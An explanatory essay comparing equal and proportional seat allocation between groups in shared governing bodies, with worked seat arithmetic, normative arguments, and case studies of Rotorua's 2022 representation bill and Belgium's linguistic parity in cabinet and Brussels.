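# Equal or Proportional Representation of Groups in Shared Governing Bodies

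## What do equal and proportional representation mean?

When several groups govern together, they can divide the seats in their shared body equally, giving each group the same number, or proportionally, giving each group seats according to its size. Belgium's national cabinet has equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, with the possible exception of the prime minister, although Dutch-speakers are clearly the larger group. Lebanon divides its parliament equally between Christians and Muslims. Proportional representation would not produce an even split in either country. The same choice now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because panels advise on it and developers collect the public's views on how their models should behave.

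Parity gives each group equal seats, or equal weight, whatever its size. Proportional allocation gives groups seats or weight in proportion to their populations. A fixed ratio is a division of seats set by law that does not change when the groups' sizes do. Parity is one fixed ratio, and lawmakers have chosen others. *Making Power-Sharing Work* (Schneckener, 2000), a comparison of European power-sharing systems, describes the Cypriot parliament of 1960, which had 35 Greek and 15 Turkish members. A group is overrepresented when its share of seats exceeds its share of the population, as Turkish Cypriots were with 30 per cent of those seats and about 18 per cent of the population.

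These terms can overlap. Parity and proportional allocation give the same result when two groups are the same size. A fixed ratio can also start out proportional and stop being so as the population changes. Suppose a constitution divides seats 60:40 between two groups because those were their shares of the population when it was drafted. If the groups are equal in number fifty years later, the first group has become overrepresented without anyone having decided that it should be.

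In everyday political talk, "proportional representation" means an electoral system in which parties win seats in proportion to their votes. Proportional allocation between groups is different because the groups may be languages or religions, and their members may not vote for parties of their own. Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart (2019), in *The Importance of Consociationalism for Twenty-First Century Politics and Political Science*, point out that a proportional electoral system alone can leave important communities underrepresented. They also distinguish systems that settle in advance which groups share power, for instance through quotas, from systems that require power-sharing but let elections determine which groups do. Strict parity belongs to the first kind, because equal seats cannot be guaranteed to groups that have not yet been identified.

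### Consociational democracy

Much of the thinking about group seats comes from the political scientist Arend Lijphart, who calls government shared among the leaders of a divided society's main groups "consociational democracy". Lijphart (2002) writes in *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000* that most of the theory's founders studied existing institutions in the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland, Austria and Lebanon, and described what those institutions had in common. The exception was the economist Arthur Lewis, who in 1965 worked out a similar design from the needs of West Africa's divided societies, without citing a working example.

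The model has four features. The most important is the grand coalition, in which the leaders of all the significant groups take part in governing. This coalition need not be a cabinet. Butenschøn (1985), in *Conflict Management in Plural Societies*, notes that the main Dutch religious and ideological communities never all sat in one cabinet and shared power partly through bodies such as the Social and Economic Council. The mutual veto, as Sisk explains in *Power Sharing and International Mediation in Ethnic Conflicts*, guarantees that the majority cannot outvote a group when that group's vital interests are at stake. Proportionality applies to seats in parliament, civil service posts and public money. Group autonomy lets each group run the matters that concern it alone, typically schooling and religious affairs. Bogaards and colleagues insist that these features form a package and that it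 is a mistake to study the effect of one in isolation. This is a fair warning for anyone who wants to adopt a seat rule from Belgium without the vetoes and the autonomy.

Within this scheme, Lijphart names proportionality as the standard and treats parity and deliberate overrepresentation of small groups as extensions of it. Schneckener likewise places both under proportional representation, which he says can use quotas set by group size, quotas set by number of voters, fixed ratios or, "in some cases", parity, as in the Belgian cabinet. He adds that small groups often hold more of the key posts than their size would suggest.

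Proportional representation allocates seats by group size alone, while equal representation, or parity, ignores size. It still makes sense to group them when the alternative is majority rule, under which the winners of an election may take every post. Both rules guarantee the losing side seats, and parity gives the smaller side more protection. But once everyone agrees that all groups should have seats, the remaining dispute is over how many, and the two rules offer competing answers.

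The two rules also need different information. Parity requires only a list of groups, while proportional allocation also requires a headcount, which someone must repeat from time to time to keep the seats in proportion. The first two of Lijphart's criteria for a completely divided society, which Butenschøn reproduces, are that an observer can identify its groups exactly and can state how many people belong to each. Few real societies meet these criteria. Lijphart concedes that it has proved very hard to measure how divided a society is. He gives the example of Belgium and Austria, which look religiously uniform unless the split between supporters of the church and anticlericals counts as a division. Doubts about which groups to list affect both rules, since both require the list.

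### Three groups and 39 seats

Suppose three groups share a governing body with 39 seats. The large group has 64 million people, the middle group 16 million and the small group 1 million, for a total of 81 million.

Parity is quickly done: 39 divided by three is 13 seats each. For proportional allocation, multiply the number of seats by each group's share of the population:

exact share = 39 × (people in the group ÷ 81 million)

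This gives 30.81 seats to the large group, 7.70 to the middle group and 0.48 to the small one. Seats cannot be divided, so a proportional rule needs a second step to round these shares. The largest-remainder method first gives each group the whole number in its share, which fills 37 seats (30, 7 and 0). The two remaining seats go to the groups with the largest fractions, the large group (0.81) and the middle group (0.70). The final allocation is 31, 8 and 0 seats.

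| Group | Parity: seats | Parity: seats per million people | Exact proportion: seats | Exact proportion: seats per million people | Largest remainder: seats | Largest remainder: seats per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (64 million) | 13 | 0.20 | 30.8 | 0.48 | 31 | 0.48 |
| Middle (16 million) | 13 | 0.81 | 7.7 | 0.48 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Small (1 million) | 13 | 13.00 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.00 |

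Seats per million people measures how equally individuals are represented. Under parity, the small group has 64 times as many seats per person as the large group. Under exact proportion, all groups have the same number per person. Rounding to whole seats changes this figure slightly for the two bigger groups, but leaves the small group's million people with no seat.

The small group gets no seats partly by an accident of the number 39. In a body of 41 seats, the exact shares would be 32.4, 8.1 and 0.51. The whole numbers would fill 40 seats, and the last would go to the small group because its fraction is the largest.

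Whether the small group gets zero seats also depends on the rounding method. *Electoral Systems and Party Systems* (Lijphart, 1994) sorts the formulas for sharing seats among party lists into two families, largest remainders and highest averages, and both work just as well for groups of people. A highest-averages method divides every group's population by the same number, rounds the results by a fixed rule, and adjusts that number until the seats add up to 39. If it rounds to the nearest whole number, as the Sainte-Laguë method does, the three groups again get 31, 8 and 0. If it rounds everything down, as the d'Hondt method does, the large and middle groups tie for the thirty-ninth seat and the small group is far from winning it. Rounding everything up, a method named after John Quincy Adams, gives 30, 8 and 1.

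All of these count as proportional methods. *Proportionality disproportionality and electoral systems*, a comparison of such methods, shows that d'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and largest remainders each come with their own index of how proportional a result is. Applied to elections between 1979 and 1989, the indices ranked countries in a broadly similar order, but the orders differed enough that an analyst has to pick one. The same thing happens in the small example. Add up the gaps between seats and exact shares, and 31, 8, 0 is closer to proportion than 30, 8, 1, by 0.96 seats against 1.63. Compare the best-served group with the worst-served one, in seats per person, and 31, 8, 0 looks much worse, because one group has none. So "proportional" leaves a real choice open, and the choice matters most for very small groups. (There are also formulas that deliberately land somewhere between 13, 13, 13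 and 31, 8, 0.)

### Presence, voice and decisive weight

"Representation" can refer to three different things that a group might want from its seats. A group is present when at least one of its members sits in the body. It has a voice when the others have to hear its case before they decide. It has decisive weight when its votes can change the decision. Sisk describes proportionality as giving minorities power, participation and influence in proportion to their size, which seems to assume that a fair share of seats provides presence, voice and decisive weight together.

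Holding seats often does not give a group decisive weight. For example, if a body with the proportional result of 31, 8 and 0 decides by simple majority, 20 votes win. If each group also votes as a bloc, meaning that its members vote together because they belong to the same group, the large group wins every vote on its own. The middle group has 8 of 39 seats, or 20.5 per cent, which is slightly more than its 19.8 per cent of the population. It is present and, by the definition above, overrepresented. It also has a voice if the chair is fair, but its eight votes never change the outcome.

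Under parity, no group can win alone, because each has 13 votes and a majority takes 20, but any two groups can win together. Every group can therefore be decisive. However, the middle and small groups, with 17 million people between them, can outvote the large group's 64 million. These results assume that each group votes as a bloc. If members of the large group often disagree with one another, the middle group's eight votes under proportional representation can easily decide a close vote, and that system seems much better for the middle group.

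The rules of a body can also separate voting weight from seats directly. In Northern Ireland's Assembly, members may register as nationalist, unionist or "Other". Stojanovic (2018) explains that Others hold seats like any other member but have less voting power than nationalists and unionists on some key legislation. Citing the political scientists John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, Stojanovic adds that this gives voters an incentive to prefer nationalists or unionists, whose votes in the Assembly are more likely to matter. If voters respond to that incentive, Others will in time win fewer seats too.

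A veto lets a group with very few seats stop a decision, however many members the other groups have. Lijphart calls this "negative minority rule", a phrase Sisk quotes. It is negative in that the group can block a law but still cannot pass one. A veto that members cast in the chamber is also no use to a group with no member there, such as the small group when seats are divided 31, 8 and 0.

Voice is the hardest of the three to measure. Thirteen members can cover more committees than one can, but whether anyone listens to them depends on how the body runs its debates. Groups can also have a voice from outside the body. Butenschøn observes that minorities and opposition groups accept their absence from a national cabinet more readily when they have other channels for influencing what it does. In bodies that only advise, no group has decisive weight over the final policy, so a group's seats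 give it a hearing and some say over the wording of the advice.

Which of the three a small group lacks matters because some remedies have much larger drawbacks than others. Giving the small group a member takes only one seat from the large group, changing the split from 31, 8, 0 to 30, 8, 1. If seats are the only tool, the large group would have to lose twelve, falling from 31 to 19, before it could no longer win every vote alone. A veto would protect the smaller groups without moving any seats beyond the one that gives the small group a member, but it would also let a group of 1 million people block the other 80 million.

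## Why give a smaller group equal seats?

Parity takes seats from the larger group, so its defenders have to explain why that group should give them up. The usual starting point is Lijphart's *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), which, according to Knappskog's *Consociationalism* (2001), extends proportionality as far as parity to protect a minority, especially where there are only two groups. If two groups differ in size, proportional allocation gives the larger one a majority and lets it govern alone, whereas no group can dominate when three or four of similar size share power. Lijphart later named the absence of a majority group and rough economic equality between groups as the two most important conditions for successful power-sharing.

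This is a practical case for equal seats, which make up for a condition that the society lacks. It leaves open whether a smaller group has any right to them. There are three further arguments for such a right.

### Founding partners

The first argument treats the groups as parties to an agreement:

1. The groups form a union by agreement, and the union needs the consent of each.
2. The smaller group will not consent to a body in which the larger group has more seats.
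3. Both groups are better off inside the union than outside it.
4. So the larger group should accept equal seats.

If the smaller group would settle for a veto on language laws and control of its own schools, the argument gives no reason to change how seats are divided. The argument also favors groups with more bargaining power. Suppose two communities are the same size, but one borders a neighboring state that would welcome it and the other is in the middle of the country with nowhere to go. Only the border community can credibly threaten to leave, so only it gets equal seats. Giving seats on that basis may be sound negotiating, but it is hard to see it as fair to both communities.

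A better version of the argument rests on a promise rather than a threat. If a people gave up its independence on the understanding that it would have equal seats, the larger group breaks that promise if it later allocates seats by population. This argument does not depend on who is stronger today. But it requires a real agreement, and it probably weakens as new generations grow up who took no part in making one.

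The US Supreme Court considered a claim of this kind in *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), a case about Alabama's legislature. Jefferson County, with more than 600,000 people, had one state senator, as did Lowndes County, with about 15,000. Defenders of such schemes pointed to the US Senate, where every state has two seats whatever its population. The Court rejected the comparison because the states had been sovereign when they bargained over the terms of their union, whereas counties had never been sovereign. On this reasoning, a group does not count as a founding partner just because it has a name and a border.

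Belgium has a stronger claim. The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. Its *Report on Electoral Rules and Affirmative Action for National Minorities' Participation* describes Belgium's Dutch-speaking and French-speaking communities as "co-dominant" at the federal level, although French-speakers are fewer. The Commission lists parity in the cabinet among the rules that protect both communities. Both might want protection because, as Lijphart explains in a passage Knappskog quotes, French-speakers feared the Dutch-speakers' numbers and Dutch-speakers feared the economic and cultural dominance of French-speakers. Belgium also has a small German-speaking community, the only one that the Commission says is generally recognized as a national minority, but the cabinet's parity does not extend to it. If parity existed to protect the weakest group, German-speakers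 would have the best claim to it, but they lack the two larger communities' position as joint owners of the state.

### Permanent minorities

A group need not have founded anything to complain that it always loses. Suppose a group of 80 people and a group of 20 share a ten-seat body, which gives them eight seats and two under proportional allocation. The argument from permanent defeat goes like this:

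1. The larger group has most of the seats, and its members vote as a bloc.
2. The groups' sizes and loyalties are stable, so the larger group will go on winning every contested vote.
3. An equal vote is worth having because it gives its holder some chance of affecting what happens.
4. So members of the smaller group are equal only on paper, and equal seats are needed to make their equality real.

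Whether the larger group keeps winning depends on the society. Lijphart (2012) argues that in deeply divided societies the main parties differ more on policy and voters' loyalties are more rigid, so the parties are less likely to take turns in power. Losing an election is easier to accept when the winners want roughly what the losers want, or when the losers can expect to win the next one, but a permanent minority has neither reassurance. In his account of the theory's development, Lijphart calls stable control by one cohesive majority "majoritarian dictatorship" and doubts that it lasts. Northern Ireland stayed peaceful under such control for four decades before violence broke out in the late 1960s.

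These cases are much stronger evidence for the complaint than for equal seats as the remedy. A veto on certain subjects, or control over its own schools, would also protect the smaller group from defeat where it has the most to lose, while keeping seats proportional to population.

If two groups have five seats each and vote as blocs, every contested vote is a tie. A tie normally leaves the existing law in place, so each group in effect has a veto over any proposal. This favors whichever group prefers the existing law. A minority gains a great deal if it wants to stop new laws against its language, but only a stronger bargaining position if it wants to repeal an old one. Knappskog notes that power-sharing governments handle yes-or-no questions by bundling several into one package, which the leaders negotiate in secret. Equal seats make such bargains necessary, which makes it harder for the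 public to see what each side gave up.

### Equal standing

Some defenders of parity argue from what a division of seats publicly expresses about the groups, rather than from who wins votes. In their view, two peoples who share a state should meet as equals whatever their populations, as two countries do when they sign a treaty. They object that proportional seats imply that the smaller people is a fraction of somebody else's country. They conclude that equal peoples should have equal seats, because their institutions should express their equality.

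People do care about equal standing, but equal seats are only one way to express it, and they give each member of the larger group less voting weight. A state can avoid this by giving two languages the same legal status or rotating the chair between the groups. Members of the larger group can also take equal seats to mean that each of them counts for less than a neighbor who speaks the other language.

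Giving groups standing also does not guarantee standing for everyone in the country. Stojanovic describes the Italian province of South Tyrol, which allocates public offices between its language groups in proportion to their size. Residents who refuse to declare an identity in the census cannot run for election. This problem comes from assigning seats to groups, whether equally or in proportion, but it is especially hard to explain away in an argument based entirely on equal recognition.

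### The case for equal persons

The main argument against parity is that each person's interests matter equally, so people who must live under common decisions should have equal power over them. In the ten-seat example, parity gives the smaller group one seat for every four people and the larger group one for every sixteen, so a member of the smaller group has four times the representation. Parity is therefore unfair to the members of the larger group, even if it is courteous to the group they would otherwise outvote.

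The classic legal statement of this view is *Reynolds v. Sims*, in which the Court held that both chambers of a state legislature must have districts of roughly equal population, since legislators represent people, not land. The philosopher Thomas Christiano offers a more fundamental argument for it. As Brighouse and Fleurbaey present it in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), some matters are unavoidably collective, everyone has interests in how they turn out, and equal consideration of those interests requires equal power over the decision.

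Defenders of parity reply that members of a permanent minority do not have equal power, because they have equal votes but never get what they vote for. Opponents answer that equality does not guarantee victory. A person who argues, votes and loses has still had an equal part in the decision, and courts can protect the rights that no majority should touch. This answer is convincing when a person merely loses often, but it is much weaker when the language they speak made them certain to lose before the debate began.

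Parity's defenders also point out that real democracies rarely follow pure majority rule. Lijphart (1991), in *Majority rule in theory and practice*, placed 25 democratic systems on a scale from majority rule to consensus and found only two that were clearly majoritarian, New Zealand and, to a lesser extent, the United Kingdom. Even New Zealand reserved several parliamentary districts for Māori, its indigenous people. This is a good answer to the claim that every limit on a majority is undemocratic, but it supports parity less than it first appears to. Parity gives votes in the smaller group more weight, while most of the devices Lijphart lists, such as coalition cabinets and constitutions that are hard to amend, restrain the majority without weighting citizens' votes unequally.

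In Europe, the Venice Commission's Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters (2002) says that reserved seats for national minorities do not in principle conflict with equal suffrage, the rule that votes should carry equal weight. It also says that a district's population per seat should differ from the norm by no more than 10 per cent, or at most 15, except in special circumstances such as protecting a minority concentrated in one area. A state can therefore favor a minority if it has a reason, but it needs a much stronger reason for a fourfold difference in the weight of votes than for a difference of a fifth.

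### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject both sides' starting points and argue that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, meaning how much the choice affects their interests. (The "proportionality" in their title refers to stakes, not population.) On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election. When stakes are very unequal, giving everyone the same power lets people who are barely affected override people whose lives will change. Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude that Christiano's premise, equal consideration of interests, supports their rule better than it supports equal power. They also argue that people have more autonomy when they have the most say over what affects them most.

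For two groups, the arithmetic is simple. Multiply each group's numbers by the average stake of its members, and divide power in the ratio of the results:

smaller group's share = (its members × their average stake) ÷ (total stakes of both groups)

Take the groups of 80 and 20 again, and set the average stake in the larger group at 1.

| Decision | Average stake, smaller group | Total stakes, larger : smaller | Seats out of ten, larger : smaller |
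|---|---|---|---|
| The defense budget | 1 | 80 : 20 | 8 : 2 |
| The language of public offices | 4 | 80 : 80 | 5 : 5 |
| Flooding the smaller group's valley for a dam | 16 | 80 : 320 | 2 : 8 |

The same principle favors proportional seats for decisions about the defense budget, equal seats for the language of public offices, and more seats for the smaller group than for the larger one for the dam. Equal seats are exactly right only when the ratio of the smaller group's average stake per member to the larger group's equals the ratio of the larger group's population to the smaller group's. Here the larger group has four times as many people, so members of the smaller group would need to have, on average, four times as much at stake.

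Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove that if each vote has a weight equal to the voter's stake, and people vote for their own interests, the vote always picks the option with the largest total benefit. Suppose a proposal would give 60 people a gain of 1 each and the other 40 a loss of 2 each. Under equal votes it passes, 60 to 40. Under weighted votes it fails, 60 to 80, which is the better result if the aim is the largest total benefit. The general proof works the same way, because the side with more total weight has more to gain in total. Weighted voting of this kind also avoids the cycles that can occur under majority voting, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because it ranks the options by a single number. The theorem still holds if gains to badly-off people count for more than the same gains to people who are doing well.

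Weighting votes by stakes can benefit everyone, not only small groups. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three voters and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one voter, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes are equal, so each voter loses the vote they care about most, but all three pass if votes are weighted by stakes.

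This principle is hard to apply when designing a governing body because the weights have to change with every choice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say explicitly that stakes must be measured separately for each pair of options, but a group has the same number of seats whether the body is voting on the defense budget or the dam. The principle therefore supports permanent parity only where the smaller group has unusually high stakes in nearly everything the body decides. Otherwise it favors more selective tools, such as letting a group run its own schools or requiring its consent on language laws.

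Stakes are also very hard to measure. Strong feelings do not count by themselves, so a survey of how much people care would not be enough. Angell and Huseby would need to know, for each person, how many interests a decision affects, how important each one is and how much the decision affects it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that any measure has to come from a general theory of justice, which divided societies tend to disagree about. Each group would also have reason to exaggerate its stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey respond to the objection that officials who could measure stakes this precisely could pick the best option themselves and skip the vote. They say officials may know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option those people prefer. This is plausible for the dam, where anyone can see who lives in the valley, but much less plausible for a year of ordinary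 legislation.

Another objection is that rich people would get extra votes because they own more things that a decision can affect. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money need not be a large interest, and that a poor community's threatened way of life may outweigh a billionaire's investment. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor ones. They discuss and reject a rival proposal by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, which avoids the problem by giving everyone the same total voting power to spread over the decisions that affect them. Under that proposal, a small group could concentrate its votes on language and ignore the defense budget, and no one would have to certify how much each person has at stake.

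### The Rotorua bill

Both sides of a 2022 dispute in Rotorua, New Zealand, used these arguments. The district council wanted ten councillors and a mayor. Under Parliament's *Rotorua District Council (Representation Arrangements) Bill*, voters on the Māori electoral roll would elect three councillors, voters on the general roll would elect another three, and the whole district would elect the other four and the mayor. The council needed a special law because the ordinary formula ties the number of Māori ward seats to population.

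SunLive's *Changes likely for Rotorua's election bill* reports 55,600 people on the general roll and 21,700 on the Māori roll. It calls them voters, though the numbers probably cover the whole population, including children. The Māori ward would have had one councillor for about 7,200 people and the general ward one for about 18,500, a 2.6-fold difference. Dividing the six ward seats proportionally would have given the Māori ward two and the general ward four. The four district-wide seats, for which everyone has an equal vote, reduce this gap. Counting all ten councillors, a person on the Māori roll would have had about 1.8 times the representation of a person on the general roll.

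New Zealand's Attorney-General, David Parker, reported in April that the bill limited the right to freedom from discrimination and, according to the NZ Herald, that this limit could not be justified. Kiwiblog, a blog critical of the bill, quotes his reasoning in *Attorney-General says Rotorua bill breaches Bill of Rights Act* (2022). Parker started from the principle that everyone should have about the same level of representation. Under the bill, people on the general roll would have less, and those who are not Māori could not escape the disadvantage by changing rolls, as Māori voters can. The opposition National Party's *Discriminatory Rotorua Local Bill should be dropped* (2022) made the same objection, using the phrase "one person, one vote".

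Supporters of the bill make a founding-partners argument from the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. New Zealand's courts have likened the relationship it created to a partnership. On this argument, if Māori take part in government as a treaty partner, their seats should not depend on their 28 per cent share of the district's population. Rawiri Waititi, a Māori member of parliament, called the bill "brave and progressive", according to the NZ Herald. The bill does not mention the treaty, and its stated purpose is "fair and effective representation".

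The treaty supports this argument with a real agreement between peoples, which Alabama's counties never had. But justifying three seats each requires further argument. The other signatory was the Crown, not the general-roll voters of a ward in one district. The treaty's third article also promised Māori the rights of British subjects, which opponents can read as a promise of equal citizenship. A partnership could take other forms too, and the bill expressly left the council free to make separate co-governance agreements with local tribes.

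The argument from permanent defeat gives the bill very little support. The Māori ward would have had three of the council's eleven votes, and general-roll voters would have been a large majority in the district-wide contests. If each group had voted as a bloc, the Māori ward would have lost with either two or three seats. On the stakes principle, equal wards would be right if people on the Māori roll had, on average, about 2.6 times as much at stake in the council's decisions as people on the general roll. That is believable for decisions about land with ancestral significance but hard to believe for rubbish collection. The bill's best support was therefore the treaty and the idea of equal standing. It would have given general-roll voters less weight to achieve a parity that would not have changed who could win a council vote.

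The Attorney-General's report could not stop Parliament from passing the bill, but the bill lost political support. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori had backed it at its first reading. RNZ (2022) reported that the Māori Development Minister, Willie Jackson, later sided with Parker and blamed an "overly enthusiastic council", and that Rotorua's mayor, Steve Chadwick, replied that legal advisers and government officials had helped the council prepare the bill. The council then asked for the bill to be put on hold, according to The Hugo Group, a business network. The New Zealand Parliament (2023) still listed it as before a select committee, and it never became law.

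## How does Belgium's equal division of the cabinet work?

Belgium has required equal numbers of ministers from its two main language groups since 1970. Article 99 of the Constitution, as translated in the Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*, limits the federal cabinet to fifteen members and allows the prime minister to be excluded from the equal split. A full cabinet therefore has seven ministers from each group and a prime minister from either. In a cabinet of fourteen, the prime minister counts as one of the seven from their group.

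Ministers who come from parliament keep the language group they had there, according to *La parité linguistique au sein du conseil des ministres* (Reuchamps, 2005), a study of the origins and use of the equal division. That group depends on the district that elected them or, for members from bilingual Brussels, on the language in which they took their oath. For ministers from outside parliament, the language of their identity card and the party that proposed them usually determine the group.

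The Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, advised in 1978 that if a minister dies or resigns, the government must restore parity as quickly as possible. Governments have found ingenious ways to do so. In January 1992, for example, two Dutch-speaking ministers left for the Flemish government and a French-speaking minister left to lead his party. The government restored parity by counting Prime Minister Wilfried Martens, whom it had previously left out of the count, as a Dutch-speaker.

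The rule does not cover secretaries of state, junior members of the government attached to a minister, because they do not belong to the cabinet. The drafters reasoned that a government might need one specialist for one task and should not have to appoint a second from the other group. Reuchamps finds that Dutch-speakers have usually held more of these posts.

German-speakers also fall outside the equal division. A German-speaking minister from outside parliament would count for neither side, while one from the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house, would count as French-speaking, because members from the German-speaking area join the French language group there. The cabinet has been limited to fifteen ministers since 1993, so appointing a German-speaker from outside parliament would leave fourteen posts for the two large groups, with no room for a prime minister outside the count.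 By 2005 no German-speaker had become a minister under the rule, and only one had been a secretary of state. The German-speaking politicians whom Reuchamps interviewed cared more about seats in the federal parliament.

### The bargain of 1970

French-speakers ran Belgium for more than a century, although the first national census, in 1846, found that 57 per cent of the population mostly spoke Flemish or Dutch. Between 1918 and 1940, 157 of 246 ministers were French-speaking. The Flemish were therefore the first to demand equal numbers in the cabinet. By the 1950s and 1960s, Dutch-speakers had nearly caught up. Five of the eleven cabinets in those decades were equal, and in the other six one side had only one or two more posts than the other. The demand for parity then came from French-speakers, who could see themselves becoming a permanent minority.

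The constitutional reform of 1970 gave the Flemish the cultural autonomy they wanted, with separate councils for the two language groups that could legislate on culture and parts of education. In return, French-speakers gained protection against being outvoted on matters that remained national. Some laws now needed a majority in each language group of both houses, as well as two-thirds of all votes. Under the alarm-bell procedure, three-quarters of a language group could suspend a bill that they believed would gravely damage relations between the communities, and send it to the cabinet for an opinion. The reform also required the cabinet to have equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers.

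The prime minister's exemption was part of the deal. The official reason was to keep the head of government above the language dispute. Reuchamps argues that the Flemish also expected to hold the post, which would give them one more member than the French-speakers. French-speaking opponents anticipated this, objecting that a prime minister would have to be bilingual and would therefore, in practice, be Flemish. Flemish politicians also asked for equal numbers in the executive of Brussels, where Dutch-speakers were the minority.

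Gaston Eyskens, the prime minister at the time, denied that any of this was haggling. But the reform needed two-thirds majorities, and the government let each house vote on its share of the articles first so that everyone could judge the balance before the final votes. Negotiators proceed this way when no side will make concessions before seeing what it will get in return.

The Volksunie, a Flemish nationalist party, raised the most pointed objection. Its senators would accept parity in a fully federal state, but argued that in a unitary state each group's power should match its share of the population. Otherwise, they said, French-speakers would have the safeguards of a federation while keeping their privileges in the central state. The objection is much weaker now that Belgium has become a federation.

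Both sides seem to have got roughly what they bargained for. Reuchamps (2007), in *La parité linguistique au sein du conseil des ministres*, a later article under the same title, examined 23 federal governments from 1970 to 2007. Reuchamps also weighted the portfolios, in case equal numbers hid an unequal share of the important ministries, and found the cabinets balanced by that measure too. Dutch-speakers usually also had the prime minister and extra secretaries of state, while French-speakers had a guarantee of equal numbers that did not depend on the next election.

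### Six million and four million

Belgium can divide its cabinet equally without counting its language groups, but how far this departs from proportional allocation can only be estimated, because Parliament abolished the language census in 1961. *Kingdom of Belgium*, by Dumont, Lagasse and colleagues, gives estimates of about six million Dutch-speakers, four million French-speakers and 71,000 German-speakers, in a population that was then 10.3 million. Earlier census results could change a municipality's official language, so each census could move the language border, usually at Flemish expense. A 1962 law fixed the border.

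On a 60:40 split, a proportional division of fourteen ministers would give Dutch-speakers 8.4 posts and French-speakers 5.6, or eight and six after rounding. Parity gives each group seven, so Dutch-speakers have one fewer than they would under a proportional division. The same is true when a Dutch-speaking prime minister is included, because the cabinet is then divided eight to seven instead of nine to six.

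Article 63 divides the Chamber's 150 seats among electoral districts by population, using the largest-remainder method, and the government revises the division every ten years. The districts have no fixed quota of Dutch- or French-speakers, but most lie on one side or the other of the language border, so each language group's share of seats is close to its share of the population. In 2014 the Dutch-speaking group had 87 members (58 per cent) and the French-speaking group had 63 (42 per cent). The Senate, which has few powers, has a fixed allocation of 35 Dutch-speaking members, 24 French-speaking members and one from the German-speaking community. The constitution therefore uses parity for the cabinet, proportional allocation for the Chamber and an unequal fixed ratio for the Senate.

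One post matters more in the cabinet than it would in the Chamber because ministers normally negotiate until nobody is still blocking a decision, rather than vote. A group's numbers still matter in these talks. A single French-speaking minister can object, but by convention a minister who cannot accept a decision resigns, and a prime minister can replace one minister much more easily than half the cabinet. The prospect of a vote also affects the talks. If Dutch-speakers had eight of the fourteen ministers, everyone would know that they would win if consensus failed.

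Reuchamps, in *La parité linguistique au sein des « gouvernements » bruxellois*, makes a similar point about the government of the Brussels Region, which must by law decide by consensus. Without parity, the two groups would not begin their discussions as equals, and consensus would protect the minority less well. In the federal cabinet, a Dutch-speaking prime minister could still side with the Dutch-speaking ministers and outvote the French-speakers eight to seven. So French-speakers rely on the cabinet's habit of deciding without a vote as well as on Article 99.

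### Equal ministers without equal support

Article 99 regulates which language ministers speak but not how many voters stand behind them. After the 2014 election Charles Michel formed a coalition of three Dutch-speaking parties, with 65 seats between them, and his own French-speaking liberal party, the MR, with 20. Together they had 85 of the Chamber's 150 seats. The cabinet had seven Dutch-speaking and seven French-speaking members, Michel included, so it met the constitutional test exactly. (All four secretaries of state were Dutch-speakers.)

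All seven French-speaking ministers came from the MR, which held 20 of the 63 French-speaking seats, just under 32 per cent. The coalition held 75 per cent of the Dutch-speaking seats. French-speakers had half the ministers, but more than two-thirds of the French-speaking members sat in opposition.

The previous government, under Elio Di Rupo, lacked a majority among Dutch speakers instead, with only 43 of the 88 Dutch-speaking seats when it took office in 2011. Constitutional lawyers have disagreed over whether Article 99 implies that a government needs the support of each language group, and Reuchamps cites Francis Delpérée and Marc Uyttendaele on opposite sides. The article contains no such requirement. To remove a government, the Chamber needs an absolute majority of all its members, regardless of language group, and the Di Rupo and Michel governments both governed for years without a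 majority in one of the groups.

French-speakers in 2014 thus had ministers in the cabinet and, because it decided by consensus, were well placed to resist any measure aimed at their language. Most of their elected members had no similar influence over pensions or taxes. A Socialist voter in Liège may not be reassured by a liberal minister who speaks French. Parity is based on the assumption that people most need protection over language, which is often untrue on ordinary economic questions.

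The present federal government does not have this weakness. Petrov's *Belgium Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) describes a five-party coalition under Bart De Wever, of the Flemish nationalist N-VA. The other Dutch-speaking parties are the Christian democratic CD&V and the socialist Vooruit, and the French-speaking parties are the MR and the centrist Les Engagés. The government took office in February 2025 with the full fifteen members, De Wever and seven ministers from each language group. Its parties had won a majority of the seats in both language groups.

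This has not made the government stable. De Wever offered to resign on 6 November 2026 after missing two deadlines for the 2027 budget, but the king refused, as Bonse (2026) reported in *Regierungskrise in Belgien*. The coalition still had no budget at the end of the month, and The Brussels Times' *Vooruit or back to the start* (2026) raised the possibility that Vooruit would leave. That would also upset parity, because Vooruit began with two ministers. Without them, the cabinet would have six Dutch-speakers and seven French-speakers, even counting De Wever as a Dutch-speaker.

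### Brussels, where each group must agree

French-speakers are a minority in Belgium but the large majority in the Brussels Region. Reuchamps puts the Dutch-speaking share there at between 10 and 20 per cent, depending on whom one asks. A law of 2001 gave Dutch-speakers a fixed 17 of the regional parliament's 89 seats and French-speakers 72, whatever the size of the groups. Before that, Dutch-speakers had only about ten members, too few to do the parliamentary work properly. The constitutional court accepted in 2003 that a Dutch-speaking vote might now weigh more than a French-speaking one, and found this proportionate to the aim. Dutch-speakers' 19 per cent of the seats is nearly twice their share of the population if they are a tenth of it, and slightly less than their share if they are a fifth.

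The government consists of a minister-president and two ministers from each group. Because the minister-president is in practice a French-speaker, the legal scholar François Jongen describes the arrangement as a fixed 60:40 division rather than parity. There are also three secretaries of state, at least one from the smaller group. French-speakers can therefore claim a majority by counting five of the eight posts, while Dutch-speakers can claim equality because each group has two ministers. This ambiguity probably helped both sides agree.

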